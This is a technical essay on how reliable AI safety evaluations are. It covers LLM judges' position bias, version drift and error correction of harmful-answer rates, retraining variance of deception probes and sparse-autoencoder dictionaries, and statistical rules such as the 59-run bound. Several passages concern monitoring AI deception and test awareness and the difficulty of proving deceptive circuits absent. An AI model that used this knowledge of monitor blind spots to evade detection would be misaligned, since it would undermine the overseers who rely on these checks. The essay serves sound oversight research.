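Qwen 3 8B gave the same verdicts when asked again more consistently than any other judge, but swapping the order of the answers changed more than a third of its verdicts on the harder questions. Its agreement with the correct answers on those questions was also among the lowest, with a kappa of 0.29. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, whose verdicts changed least when the order was swapped, had kappas above 0.84. Norman and colleagues suppressed the models' written reasoning to make the comparison fair, so judges that reason before answering might do better.

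They recommend that anyone who reports high repeat agreement also check position bias, which is the distance between 50% and the share of wins that go to the answer shown first, and they set the limit at 0.10. This check can miss many changed verdicts because changes in opposite directions cancel out. On MT-Bench, MiniMax M2.7 had a position bias of only 0.02 but a swap rate of 18.1%. Yang and colleagues found a similar swap rate, 14.7%, for the same model on other data. An evaluator should therefore report the swap rate itself.

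The judge in entry 4 grades one answer at a time, so it has no pair to swap. But the developer chose its prompt, and a different wording might have produced different verdicts. Yagubyan wrote two prompts with the same meaning and tried them on ten questions with both judges. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 cases. Each majority came from only 20 trials, so one or two of those changes could be due to chance.

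Passing all of these tests would not show that a judge is right. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small judges score 300 answers three times each on a scale from 0 to 100. One gave identical scores all three times for 97.3% of answers, and the other for 92.3%. Their scores correlated at only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average of nine human raters, who agreed closely with one another. The more repeatable judge also scored answers 23 points too high on average.

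### Would another judge agree?

Scores usually vary more between judges than between repeated runs of the same judge. Dalerci and colleagues had three judges from different companies score the same answers between 0 and 1. The standard deviation of an answer's score was about 0.05 across repeated runs of one judge, and 0.10 to 0.22, depending on the criterion, across the three judges. Alpha between judges ranged from 0.42 to 0.68. The judges also ranked the answers differently, so they differed in more than strictness.

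The problem is clearest in safety verdicts. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) studied these for the Canadian AI Safety Institute in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*. They had one model answer 300 requests for regulated advice or automated decisions, such as estimating a credit score, and 56 requests involving violence, crime or similar harms. They translated everything from English into French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu. Six judges then answered six yes-or-no questions about each response: whether it refused, was safe, was helpful, explained itself, gave warnings and took account of the user's culture.

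The judges agreed no more than chance would predict on whether responses to requests for regulated advice were safe. In English, pairs of judges agreed on 74% of verdicts, but alpha was −0.04, and it was close to zero in every other language. For violence and similar harms, alpha was 0.60 in English and ranged from 0.42 to 0.61 across the six languages. Those responses were easier to grade because the model had mostly refused the requests. The judges agreed most on whether a response was a refusal, with an alpha of about 0.9, and showed almost no agreement on cultural sensitivity.

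Much of the disagreement over regulated advice came from judges applying different standards for what is unsafe. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the responses unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice, while most other judges labelled them safe. A single dissenting judge can produce figures like these. If five judges called every response safe and a sixth called every response unsafe, pairs of judges would agree on two thirds of verdicts and alpha would be −0.2. Running the judges again would not resolve this disagreement, so the evaluator has to decide whether unlicensed financial advice counts as harm and write that decision into the prompt.

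Vishnubhotla and colleagues also checked each judge against itself. Alpha for safety verdicts on paraphrases of the same regulated advice ranged from 0.08 to 0.65, depending on the judge. GPT-4o Mini gave the same safety verdict to every piece of regulated advice in all six languages, so it agreed with itself 100% of the time, and alpha was undefined because the verdicts did not vary. A judge that never flags anything would also be perfectly repeatable, but it would produce a harmful-answer rate of zero for entry 4.

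### New versions, silent updates and retired models

Even a new version of the same judge can change a result. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had successive versions of three open-weight models score the same machine-learning research proposals. They describe a judge's score for a proposal as

score = *g*(*w*·*z* + *b*)

where *z* contains the judge's assessments on separate criteria, *w* weights those criteria, *b* sets overall strictness and *g* converts the total into a score. If only *b* changes, every proposal moves in the same direction and the evaluator can adjust for the shift. If *w* changes, some proposals trade places, and the evaluator has to score everything again with the new judge. If *g* flattens, the judge gives nearly everything the same score and the evaluator should not use it.

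Moving from Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 mainly made scores more lenient, by about 0.3 standard deviations. If the harm scores from entry 4's judge follow a bell curve and it flags the top 0.8%, a shift of that size with the same threshold would cut the flagged share to about 0.3%, with no change in the answers. Mistral-Small 3.2 failed more completely. It gave 93% of proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals that the previous version had ranked in the top 30% dropped out of that group. Its written comments were still specific to each proposal, so someone reading a few would not have noticed the failure. The same version still distinguished good from bad in code reviews.

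Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls on a fixed set of examples before anyone relies on a new version. The audit checks, in order, whether the scores have bunched together, whether the ranking has changed more than it does between runs of one version, and whether only the average has shifted. They set the thresholds after seeing some of their data, but the audit then correctly diagnosed two more pairs of models.

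Retraining a fine-tuned judge also creates a new version, and nobody seems to have measured how much the verdicts vary with the training seed. The nearest evidence is that reward models differing only in fine-tuning seed picked different summaries on 14% of prompts. A developer that fine-tunes its own judge should retrain it a few times with different seeds and compare the verdicts on the same saved answers.

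Many developers access their judge through a provider's interface and do not control when it changes. Norman and colleagues warn that providers update hosted models, sometimes silently, and describe their own figures as a snapshot of March and April 2026. An evaluator who sees the harmful-answer rate rise may therefore not know whether the tested model or the judge has changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulates silent updates to study this problem, either by replacing the judge with a smaller model or by giving it a stricter scoring prompt.

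An evaluator can check whether a judge has changed by having it grade the same saved answers at regular intervals. The evaluator should first run the judge on them several times in quick succession to learn how many verdicts normally differ between runs of an unchanged judge. If a later run differs from the earlier ones on clearly more answers than that, the judge has probably changed. If the verdicts on the saved answers hold steady while the rate on new answers rises, the cause probably lies in the new answers. But steady verdicts on saved answers do not guarantee accuracy on new ones. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge can come to agree less with human evaluators when users behave differently or the developer's policy changes, so the evaluator should also renew the human labels used to check it.

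Once a provider retires a hosted judge model, nobody can repeat the evaluation. A reviewer can use stored verdicts to check the arithmetic, but not to find out how the judge would have graded a new answer or responded to a reworded prompt. A reviewer who has the exact files for an open-weight judge can still run it. For a retired hosted model, the best substitute is to give the saved answers to another judge and check both judges against the same human labels, which tests whether the conclusion holds, as a safety case requires.

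### Correcting the rate for the judge's errors

Two numbers describe how often a judge is wrong. Sensitivity is the share of truly harmful answers that it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless answers that it leaves unflagged. If θ is the true rate of harmful answers, the rate that the judge reports will on average be

observed rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

The first part is correct flags and the second is false alarms. Solving for θ gives

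true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimates of how common a condition is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language-model judges.

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 flags 3% of answers, the corrected rate of harmful answers is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01/0.88, or about 1.1%. Out of 10,000 answers, about 114 are harmful, and the judge flags 102 of them. It also flags about 198 of the 9,886 harmless ones, so two thirds of its 300 flags are false alarms.

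If the specificity is one percentage point lower, at 0.97, the numerator becomes 0.03 + 0.97 − 1 = 0. The corrected rate of harmful answers is then also 0, because false alarms alone would account for every flag. At 0.96 the formula gives a negative rate, which means either that the judge's specificity on these answers is higher than estimated or that chance has distorted one of the figures.

The developer never knows sensitivity and specificity exactly. It has to estimate them from a calibration set, which is a sample of answers that both people and the judge have labelled. Write *p* for the observed rate, *s* for sensitivity and *c* for specificity, with *n* test answers, *m*₀ harmless calibration answers and *m*₁ harmful ones. The variance of the corrected rate is then approximately

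[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² *c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₀ + θ² *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] / (*s* + *c* − 1)²

The three terms in the numerator come from the limited number of test answers and the uncertainty in specificity and sensitivity, respectively. When harm is rare, θ² is tiny and (1 − θ)² is close to one, so most of the calibration uncertainty comes from specificity.

Suppose the developer in the 3% example has 10,000 test answers and a calibration set of 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful ones. If it treated the two error rates as exact, the 95% interval would run from about 0.8% to 1.5%. With the full method of Lee and colleagues, which adds small-sample adjustments and cuts the interval off at zero, it runs from 0 to 2.1%. Uncertainty about specificity accounts for 87% of the variance, so the developer could narrow the interval by adding harmless calibration answers, while adding test answers would hardly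 help. Under the paper's rule for dividing a labelling budget, the developer would label about 14 harmless answers for every harmful one.

The correction works well when its assumptions hold. In simulations with a fairly inaccurate judge, the corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while intervals around the raw rate almost never did. Lee and colleagues also show that the calibration set can contain a different proportion of harmful answers from the test set. It can therefore include more harmful answers than a random sample, which might contain only ten in 1,000.

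But the judge's error rates must be the same on both sets, which is a demanding assumption for safety. A developer short of harmful examples may take blatant ones from an older model, and a judge that catches 95% of those could catch far fewer subtle ones. The differences between regulated advice and violence suggest that one pair of error rates will not fit every kind of harm. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the rates separately for groups of answers, such as short and long ones, and the same approach would work for categories of harm.

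Their analysis also implies that a judge may not be worth correcting when harmful answers are rare. If sensitivity and specificity are equal and 1% of answers are harmful, both must exceed about 99% before the corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than using the same number of human labels directly on test answers. In the 3% example, 1,100 human labels on randomly chosen test answers would give a margin of about 0.6 percentage points, compared with 1.1 when those labels are used for calibration.

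### The harmful-answer rate in entry 4

The developer can state that this version of the judge, with this prompt and these settings, flagged 80 of 10,000 saved answers, but can't yet claim that the true rate is below its 1% limit.

False alarms cannot be very common, because a specificity of 0.98 would have produced about 200 of them and the judge raised only 80 flags. Missed harm is the greater threat to the claim. If all 80 flags are correct and the judge's sensitivity is 0.90, the estimated rate is 0.89%, and the upper end of the interval rises from 0.99% to about 1.1%. If the specificity is 0.995 instead of 1, most of the flags are false alarms and the estimate falls to 0.3%. The file reports neither sensitivity nor specificity, so readers cannot tell which correction applies.

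The most direct remedy is for people to read all 80 flagged answers and a random sample of the other 9,920. These labels come from the test set itself, so the developer need not assume that error rates carry over from other data. Suppose the readers confirm 60 of the flags and find 3 harmful answers among 3,000 unflagged ones. That implies about 10 harmful answers among all 9,920 unflagged ones, so the estimate is 70 harmful answers, or 0.7%, with a 95% interval that ends just below 1%. A sample of 500 unflagged answers would be too small. Even if the readers found nothing harmful in it, the rate among unflagged answers could still be as high as 0.6%, which would add 60 harmful answers and bring the total to 120, or 1.2%.

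The developer should also give the saved answers to a judge from another provider and run the original judge with a reworded prompt. If the second judge flags 300 answers, people should read those the original judge passed. If most of them are harmless, the second judge is merely stricter and the developer can keep the 0.7% figure. If 50 of them are harmful, the total is at least 110 and the claim fails. If the readers can't agree, for example about financial advice, the developer should define harm more precisely and report that category separately.

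## When is it enough to test the one artefact in use?

Testing only the deployed artefact is enough when the claim is about that artefact's error rate on inputs like the ones in the test. To claim that a training recipe works or that a feature corresponds to a concept, a developer needs to retrain the artefact several times and test each version. Even retraining many times cannot by itself show that a model contains nothing dangerous.

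### The case against retraining

The deception probe in entry 1 of the invented file doesn't change after training, so its miss rate on a given population of deceptive answers is fixed. A random sample of 2,000 such answers gives an unbiased estimate of that rate. The interval of 3.2% to 4.95% is equally sound whether the training seed happened to produce a good probe or a poor one. A probe trained with another seed would be a different artefact, and the developer doesn't need to test it because it has no plan to use it.

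This argument requires the developer to choose the probe before looking at its test results. If the developer trained 100 probes and kept the one that missed the fewest of these 2,000 answers, the 4% would be partly luck. Testing the chosen probe on a fresh sample of answers would solve that problem without retraining.

Retraining might also reveal little of importance. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) reports 60,000 training runs of the same small image classifier with different seeds. Accuracy on the 10,000 test images averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points and a gap of 1.4 points between the best and worst runs. Jordan then split the test images in half. The quarter of runs with the highest accuracy on the first half were only 0.02 points above average on the second, so nearly all of their advantage was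 luck with particular images.

If a run's errors on different images are independent, the variance of the test error between runs is

(1/*n*²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

where εᵢ is the share of runs that get image *i* wrong. This formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed figure was 0.149. From the small excess, Jordan estimated how much the runs would differ on an unlimited supply of similar images, and got a standard deviation of only about 0.03 points.

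For binary classifiers, Jordan derives a simpler approximation of the variance between runs, error rate/(2*n*), where *n* is the number of test items. It assumes that the runs are calibrated as a group, so that among items that 30% of the runs call positive, about 30% really are positive. For a classifier that gets 4% of 2,000 items wrong, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.32 points between equally good runs. A retrained classifier with an error rate of 4.4% would therefore not be clearly worse.

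Jordan found two exceptions, unstable training and unfamiliar inputs. When he fine-tuned two language models 1,000 times each, the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.21 points for BERT-Base but 2.08 for the larger BERT-Large, whose training was less stable. For classifiers trained on ordinary photographs, the standard deviation was 0.034 points on similar photographs and 0.257 on sketches. Safety monitors often face unfamiliar inputs, because users and new models behave in ways that the test set did not cover.

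### What equal test scores leave open

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) measured how much models that do equally well on familiar data can differ on unfamiliar data. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in seed. Accuracy on ordinary photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A classifier's score on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its score on the altered ones.

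Language models showed the same pattern. D'Amour and colleagues pre-trained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. All the models' ratings agreed closely with human ratings, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90. But the correlation between each model's gender-occupation associations and US employment statistics ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7. The training task required accurate ratings but did not determine how much a model should rely on gender stereotypes, so that depended partly on the seed.

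The deployed probe's behaviour under new conditions may therefore be due to chance in its random seed. Its measured miss rate still holds, but only for the kind of answers tested. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that the result of a stress test (a test on deliberately unusual inputs) applies to one trained model, not to the method that produced it. If the developer can collect answers from the new conditions, it is best to test the deployed probe on them, and testing probes trained with other seeds adds little.

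Retraining is more useful when nobody can sample the conditions of use in advance. The developer can build several plausible stress tests and run ten retrained probes on each. Suppose all ten miss about 4% on the ordinary test but between 3% and 30% on a stress test. The training data evidently do not determine how a probe behaves on that stress test. Even if the deployed probe does well on it, the developer has little reason to expect the probe to do well under related, untested conditions.

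### Verdicts that depend on the choice of model

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) examines how many individual verdicts would change if a developer had chosen another model of similar accuracy. In one example, four linear classifiers judge 100 items in four equal groups. Each classifier gets a different group wrong, so all are 75% accurate. Switching between any two changes 50 verdicts, and no item receives the same verdict from all four.

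They define two measures. Let *h*₀ be the chosen model, and let *h* range over every competing model whose error rate is at most ε higher. Then

discrepancy = max over *h* of (1/*n*) Σ [*h*(*x*ᵢ) ≠ *h*₀(*x*ᵢ)]

ambiguity = (1/*n*) Σ max over *h* of [*h*(*x*ᵢ) ≠ *h*₀(*x*ᵢ)]

where the brackets equal 1 if the two verdicts differ and 0 otherwise. Discrepancy is the largest share of verdicts that a switch to a single competitor could change. Ambiguity is the share of items on which at least one competitor disagrees with the chosen model. In the example, discrepancy is 50% and ambiguity is 100%.

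Marx and colleagues applied the measures to COMPAS, a dataset about whether criminal defendants reoffend. Among linear classifiers at most one percentage point less accurate than the best, discrepancy was over 17% and ambiguity was 44%. These are worst-case figures because the search covered every such classifier, including many that no ordinary training run would produce.

The more accurate two models are, the less they can disagree. When they give opposite yes-or-no verdicts on an item, one of them must be wrong, so they cannot disagree on more items than their combined number of errors. If a competing probe also missed 4% of the deceptive answers in entry 1, the two probes could disagree on at most 8% of them, or 160 of 2,000.

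Whether such conflicts matter depends on how the developer uses the verdicts. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, distinguish effects on aggregate properties, such as an error rate, from effects on individuals. Entry 1 reports an aggregate, but an investigator who relies on the probe's verdict about one conversation is like a bank that refuses a loan an equally accurate model would have approved. Black and colleagues argue that accuracy alone cannot justify such a decision. They want developers to state which other properties matter, select models on those properties and document the choice.

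Stricter selection will not make all models agree. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) cites Ganesh, who found that extra selection criteria do not solve the problem in deep learning, and Paes and colleagues, who showed that some multiplicity is inevitable with finite data. A developer therefore has to decide which disagreements would undermine its claim.

### Four kinds of claim

The need for retraining depends on what the developer wants to claim.

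| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| A rate for one artefact | This probe misses fewer than 5% of deceptive answers like those tested | A random sample of such answers, with no retraining |
| A recipe works | Probes trained this way miss fewer than 5% | Retrainings, including some on other base models |
| A direction represents a concept | This feature is active when the model recognises a test | Retrainings on new data, and tests of what the direction does |
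| Nothing dangerous is present | The model has no feature for deceiving users | Evidence that the search would have found one, and searches by other methods |

A developer makes the second kind of claim, about the recipe, when it plans to train a new probe for each model release and rely on the old test results. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes in the same way between an artefact and the procedure that created it, and proposes summarising a procedure by its average performance over seeds. That average suits research comparisons but can mislead in a safety case. If half of all retrained probes miss 2% of deceptive answers and the other half miss 6%, the average is 4%, but half of the releases still break the 5% limit. The developer therefore needs to know how often a new probe would meet the limit, unless it avoids the recipe claim by testing every new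 probe before use.

Some conclusions about a training recipe hold when the model is retrained, even if the scores change. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned five copies of each of several models, changing only the seed. Fine-tuning substantially increased harmful behaviour in every case, but in the most variable case the harmfulness score could be 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed. A limit of 0.75 would therefore have passed some copies and failed others.

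Claims about concepts need more evidence than stable verdicts. Black and colleagues cite two credit-scoring models that made the same prediction for every applicant, although one based its decisions on gender and the other on income and tax payments. So matching outputs don't show that two models work in the same way. For entry 2, the developer still needs the retrained dictionaries and the removal test described earlier, because even a random network's features can have convincing labels.

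### Why absence is the hardest claim

One convincing example can show that a model has a dangerous feature, but to show that it has none, a developer has to rule out every place where one could be. The essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* argues that rigorously proving the absence of circuits for deception seems extremely hard, because researchers may have missed them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a researcher can miss one by choosing the wrong layer, dictionary size, sparsity penalty or data.

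The features in a dictionary also depend on the random seed used in training. In the main GPT-2 experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues, a feature had on average about a 75% chance of recurring in another run. A second dictionary of 16,384 features would contain roughly 4,000 with no match in the first. Most of these are probably harmless, but a developer who stopped after one dictionary would never have examined them.

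More retrainings reduce this risk only up to a point. Suppose that a dangerous feature exists. Let *b* be the chance that no dictionary from this recipe could reveal it, perhaps because the developer is looking at the wrong layer. Otherwise, let each dictionary have an independent chance *d* of revealing it. The chance that *k* dictionaries all miss it is

*b* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *d*)ᵏ

If, for illustration, *b* = 0.2 and *d* = 0.6, one dictionary misses the feature 52% of the time and five all miss it 21% of the time. Retraining more dictionaries cannot bring the figure below 20%. To reduce *b*, the developer has to search differently, for example at other layers, with probes or through behavioural tests. The developer can also plant known dangerous behaviours in copies of the model and see how many a team finds without being told what to look for, although planted behaviours may be easier to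 find than natural ones.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) presents a method that limits the expected share of false positives among the features a search returns, for instance to 10% of 129 discoveries. Such a guarantee supports a claim that certain features are real, but not a claim that the search found every dangerous feature. A search that returns nothing has no false positives, so it meets any such limit however many dangerous features it missed.

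Claims that a behaviour is absent depend on the miss rate in the same way. Suppose the deception probe flags none of 10,000 answers drawn at random from real use. If it catches 96% of deceptive answers, as it did in testing, the true rate of deception is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. If the deception in real use is of an unfamiliar kind and the probe catches only 10% of it, the limit rises to 0.3%, but the lack of flags would not reveal this.

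### Agreement is not validity

Poor agreement between retrainings can count against an artefact's validity. If the scores from two retrained artefacts have a correlation of ρ, a typical artefact's scores cannot have a correlation with the truth above √ρ, because noise that differs from run to run is not correlated with the truth. For example, if the correlation between retrainings is 0.64, the correlation with the truth is at most 0.8. Perfect agreement removes this limit but does not show that the artefact is valid.

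Retrained artefacts can all have the same fault because they share training data, labels and design. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin lesion classifier that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors had used to mark lesions they judged cancerous. The ink carried information that the rest of the image might lack, so the most accurate model on those data would have to use it. The ink would be missing whenever the classifier was used before a doctor had seen the patient, but retraining would produce the same fault with every seed. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, to distinguish it from underspecification, where different seeds produce different faults. Probes for test awareness that respond to the format of a question also have a structural fault.

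A developer can look for structural faults by changing what the retrainings share, such as by collecting answers from another source, having new raters label them or asking another team to build the artefact independently. It should also check the artefact against trusted labels for the intended task, because an artefact that does well on one task may not do well on another. When Norman and colleagues ranked 21 judges by their agreement with reference labels, Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on chatbot conversations and twentieth on harder questions with objectively correct answers.

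### The underlying model has usually had only one training run

Developers can retrain a probe many times, but they usually train the frontier model underneath it only once. Every retrained probe reads activations from that same model, so differences between the probes do not measure how well probes would work if the model were trained again.

The pre-training run can matter for safety. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared failure rates on individual test prompts across models of one billion parameters. The correlation was 0.81 for models with the same data and safety training but different pre-training seeds, and 0.98 for models built on the same pre-training run. Repeating the pre-training from the same seed gave a correlation of only 0.84, so recording the seed would not have solved the problem. Chang and colleagues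 also cite an earlier project that trained ten models of seven billion parameters at about 15,000 GPU-hours each, and frontier models need far more.

Researchers have therefore studied repeated pre-training mainly in small models. Sellam and colleagues released 25 BERT-Base models, each pre-trained with a different seed. The original BERT fell within their range on most tasks, but beat all 25 on one and did worse than all 25 on another. Differences in the training set-up may explain part of this, but anyone who judged the recipe by the original model alone would have misjudged it on those two tasks.

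van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, extended the comparison to more modern language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy was mostly stable across seeds. Agreement on individual multiple-choice answers was only moderate, with a kappa of about 0.5. Two runs were clear outliers, both of them at the largest size, and the training loss of both had spiked. With two outliers in ten runs, the 95% interval for the share of outliers at that size runs from about 3% to 56%, so the experiment cannot show whether larger models are more prone to them.

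Collections that contain several versions of the same small model are useful for testing methods. A developer can build the same kind of probe or dictionary on ten versions and count how often the method works. If it fails on four of them, the developer should not assume that it will work on the next frontier model. But the collections cannot show how much a frontier model would vary between runs, because their models are far smaller, have had no safety training and may be too weak to show the behaviour of interest, such as recognising a test.

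The released model is a fixed artefact that the developer can test directly, so the missing repetitions do not undermine a claim about it. They matter when the developer generalises to other models or carries an old artefact over to a new one. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that a dictionary failed badly when applied directly to another pre-training run of the same small model, but mostly worked again after a rotation of the activation space, learned from a single batch of activations. A developer that skipped the rotation could get a reading of zero from a safety-relevant feature simply because the new model represents the same information in a different direction.

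Successive releases provide some of the missing evidence about a recipe. If newly trained probes have met the 5% limit on four frontier models in a row, the recipe has worked while data, size and seed all changed together. But a recipe that fails half the time would still produce four successes about 6% of the time, so the developer should test the fifth probe too.

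## How many retrainings are enough, and how should the spread be reported?

The number of retrainings a claim needs depends on what failure rate is acceptable. If five retrained probes all meet the developer's limit, the recipe could still fail up to 45% of the time, at the usual 95% confidence. Getting that upper bound below 5% takes 59 retrainings with no failures. Few developers can afford to train 59 large reward models, so many files will have to report a handful of runs without overstating what they show.

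### What counts as a repetition

Suppose a developer trains *S* probes with different seeds, tests them all on the same answers and averages their scores. As an estimate of how well the recipe performs, that average has variance

Var(average) = σ²_seed/*S* + σ²_item

where σ_seed is the standard deviation between seeds on those answers, and σ_item is the standard error that comes from having tested these answers and no others. More seeds shrink only the first term, because all the probes share one test set.

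If σ_seed is 2 points and σ_item is 0.5, the total standard error is √(4 + 0.25) = 2.06 points with one seed and √(0.8 + 0.25) = 1.02 with five. Quadrupling the number of test answers would halve σ_item, but with one seed the total would only fall to 2.02. Test answers are easier to add than training runs, but a developer who reports thousands of them from one training run has done little to reduce the total error.

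Asking a model the same questions again doesn't replace retraining either. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that the randomness in a model's answers is independent from one question to the next, so it largely averages out over a long test. A training seed affects every answer at once, so a longer test will not average out an unlucky run.

A developer has to measure both training noise and evaluation noise, because training noise can be much larger but isn't always. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) trained short prompts for a model that reads images and text. Across three training seeds, the standard deviation was 12% to 43% of the average score, depending on the dataset. Across three evaluations of the same trained prompt, it was at most 5%. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), three training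 runs of a mathematics model had a spread of 0.3 points, about the same as the spread between repeated evaluations.

Some evaluations are too noisy to compare retrained artefacts. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) ran a set of benchmarks five times on one unchanged dictionary. Several scores were steady, but one measure of how selectively features affect a concept varied by 16% to 39% when it used only a few features. A developer who evaluated two dictionaries once each on that score would mostly be comparing noise.

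### When every retraining passes

Many safety claims reduce to a pass or a fail, such as whether a probe misses fewer than 5% of deceptive answers. If a retraining fails with probability *q*, then *n* independent retrainings all pass with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *q* is the value at which such a run of passes would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

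| Retrainings, all passing | Upper bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

For 20 runs or more, 3/*n* is a good approximation.

The bound covers only what the developer varied. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained dictionaries on artificial activations built from 256 known directions, with 20 seeds in each of ten settings. None of the 200 dictionaries recovered all the directions. The 95% upper bound on the chance of full recovery is 13.9% for each setting and 1.5% for all 200 runs pooled. Plascencia offers the pooled figure only as a description, because the true chance may differ between settings. The 20 runs in each setting also shared their training data, so the 13.9% bound applies only to changes in starting weights.

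Pooling would be just as doubtful for a developer who trained ten probes on each of six language models. With only ten passes per model, the bound for any one model is still 26%, even though the sixty pooled passes appear to be enough for the 5% bound.

### The 59-run rule in nuclear safety

Nuclear engineers have used the same arithmetic for decades. They have to show, for example, that the metal cladding around the fuel would stay below a temperature limit if the reactor lost coolant. They simulate the accident 59 times, drawing the many uncertain inputs at random each time, and compare the highest temperature with the limit. The chance that at least one of 59 runs falls in the hottest 5% of possible outcomes is 1 − 0.95⁵⁹ = 95.2%. If the highest temperature is below the limit, they can say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of possible outcomes are below it too.

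The statistician Samuel Wilks published the underlying method in 1941 to solve a problem in factory quality control. *Basis of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainties (BEPU) Methodologies in Deterministic Safety Analysis* (Mendizábal Sanz, 2024), a book published by Spain's nuclear regulator, gives this "95/95" level as the regulatory standard. It also notes that each simulation can count as a pass or a fail, which makes the 59-run rule identical to the bound in the table. The runs must be a random sample, which for a learned artefact rules out choosing seeds that worked well before.

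A developer who expects an occasional failure can plan for more runs. *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (Hallee and Metzroth, Idaho National Laboratory, 2017) lists the numbers of runs that still support a 95/95 statement when engineers compare a value ranked below the highest with the limit. The developer can therefore allow one failure in 93 runs, two in 124 or three in 153. Hallee and Metzroth recommended 153 runs for their own simulations because the highest of 59 values varies a lot between sets of runs and usually lies far above the 95th percentile.

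The developer has to choose the number of runs in advance. If a recipe fails exactly 5% of the time, and the developer plans 59 runs but extends to 93 after seeing one failure, the chance of wrongly approving the recipe rises from 4.8% to about 7.5%.

Pál and Makai (2013), in *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis*, criticise the 59-run rule more fundamentally. They simulated a device that broke its limit in 1% of its possible states and applied the rule 100 times. In 55 of those trials, none of the 59 runs broke the limit. The expected rate is 0.99⁵⁹, or about 55%, and a 95/95 statement allows one bad outcome in 20. But a developer worried about a rare collapse in training would need hundreds of runs to have a good chance of seeing one.

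Pál and Makai also show that testing each limit separately can mislead. In one sample of 100 runs, two runs broke the first limit and two others broke the second. Tested alone, each limit had, with 95% confidence, at least a 93.8% probability of being met. But only 96 runs met both limits, which lowers the bound to 91.1% for meeting them together. In entry 1, a retrained probe should therefore pass only if it meets its limits on both missed deception and false alarms.

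### A feature that recurs in 18 of 19 runs

For entry 2, suppose the developer trains 19 new dictionaries, and 18 contain a counterpart of the feature labelled "awareness of being tested". The estimated reappearance probability is 18/19, or 94.7%. The usual formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, gives an interval from 85% to 105%, but a probability cannot exceed 100%.

An exact interval, named after Clopper and Pearson, avoids this by using the binomial distribution directly. Its lower end is the probability *p* at which 18 or more recurrences would have a 2.5% chance:

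19*p*¹⁸(1 − *p*) + *p*¹⁹ = 0.025

The solution is *p* = 0.74. The upper end is 0.999, the probability at which 18 or fewer reappearances would have a 2.5% chance. So the developer can report a reappearance probability of 95%, with a 95% interval from 74% to 99.9%. These data would not be surprising for a feature that is absent from a fifth of all dictionaries.

Even 19 recurrences out of 19 would give a one-sided lower bound of only 85%. Pál and Makai recommend the same kind of interval for safety analysis, where at least 99 of 100 runs must pass to support a 95/95 statement. They warn that exact intervals are conservative, meaning that they cover the true value more often than the stated 95%, but that fault is tolerable in a safety file.

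### What three runs can say about the spread

Results from a single seed can show a spurious trend. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a competition entry whose test error fell from 4.9% to 3.5% as its training set grew. With three new seeds at each size, the trend disappeared, and average errors stayed between 3.97% and 4.07%. In one of the submitted models, changing the seed could flip 17 of the 35 errors.

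In a similar case on a larger scale, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, spent weeks comparing recipes for fine-tuning language models to reason in Greek. They then trained one configuration of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model three times, changing only the seed. The models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a 1,000-question test. That 7.7-point range was larger than any difference they had measured between recipes, so they withdrew five conclusions they had already written down.

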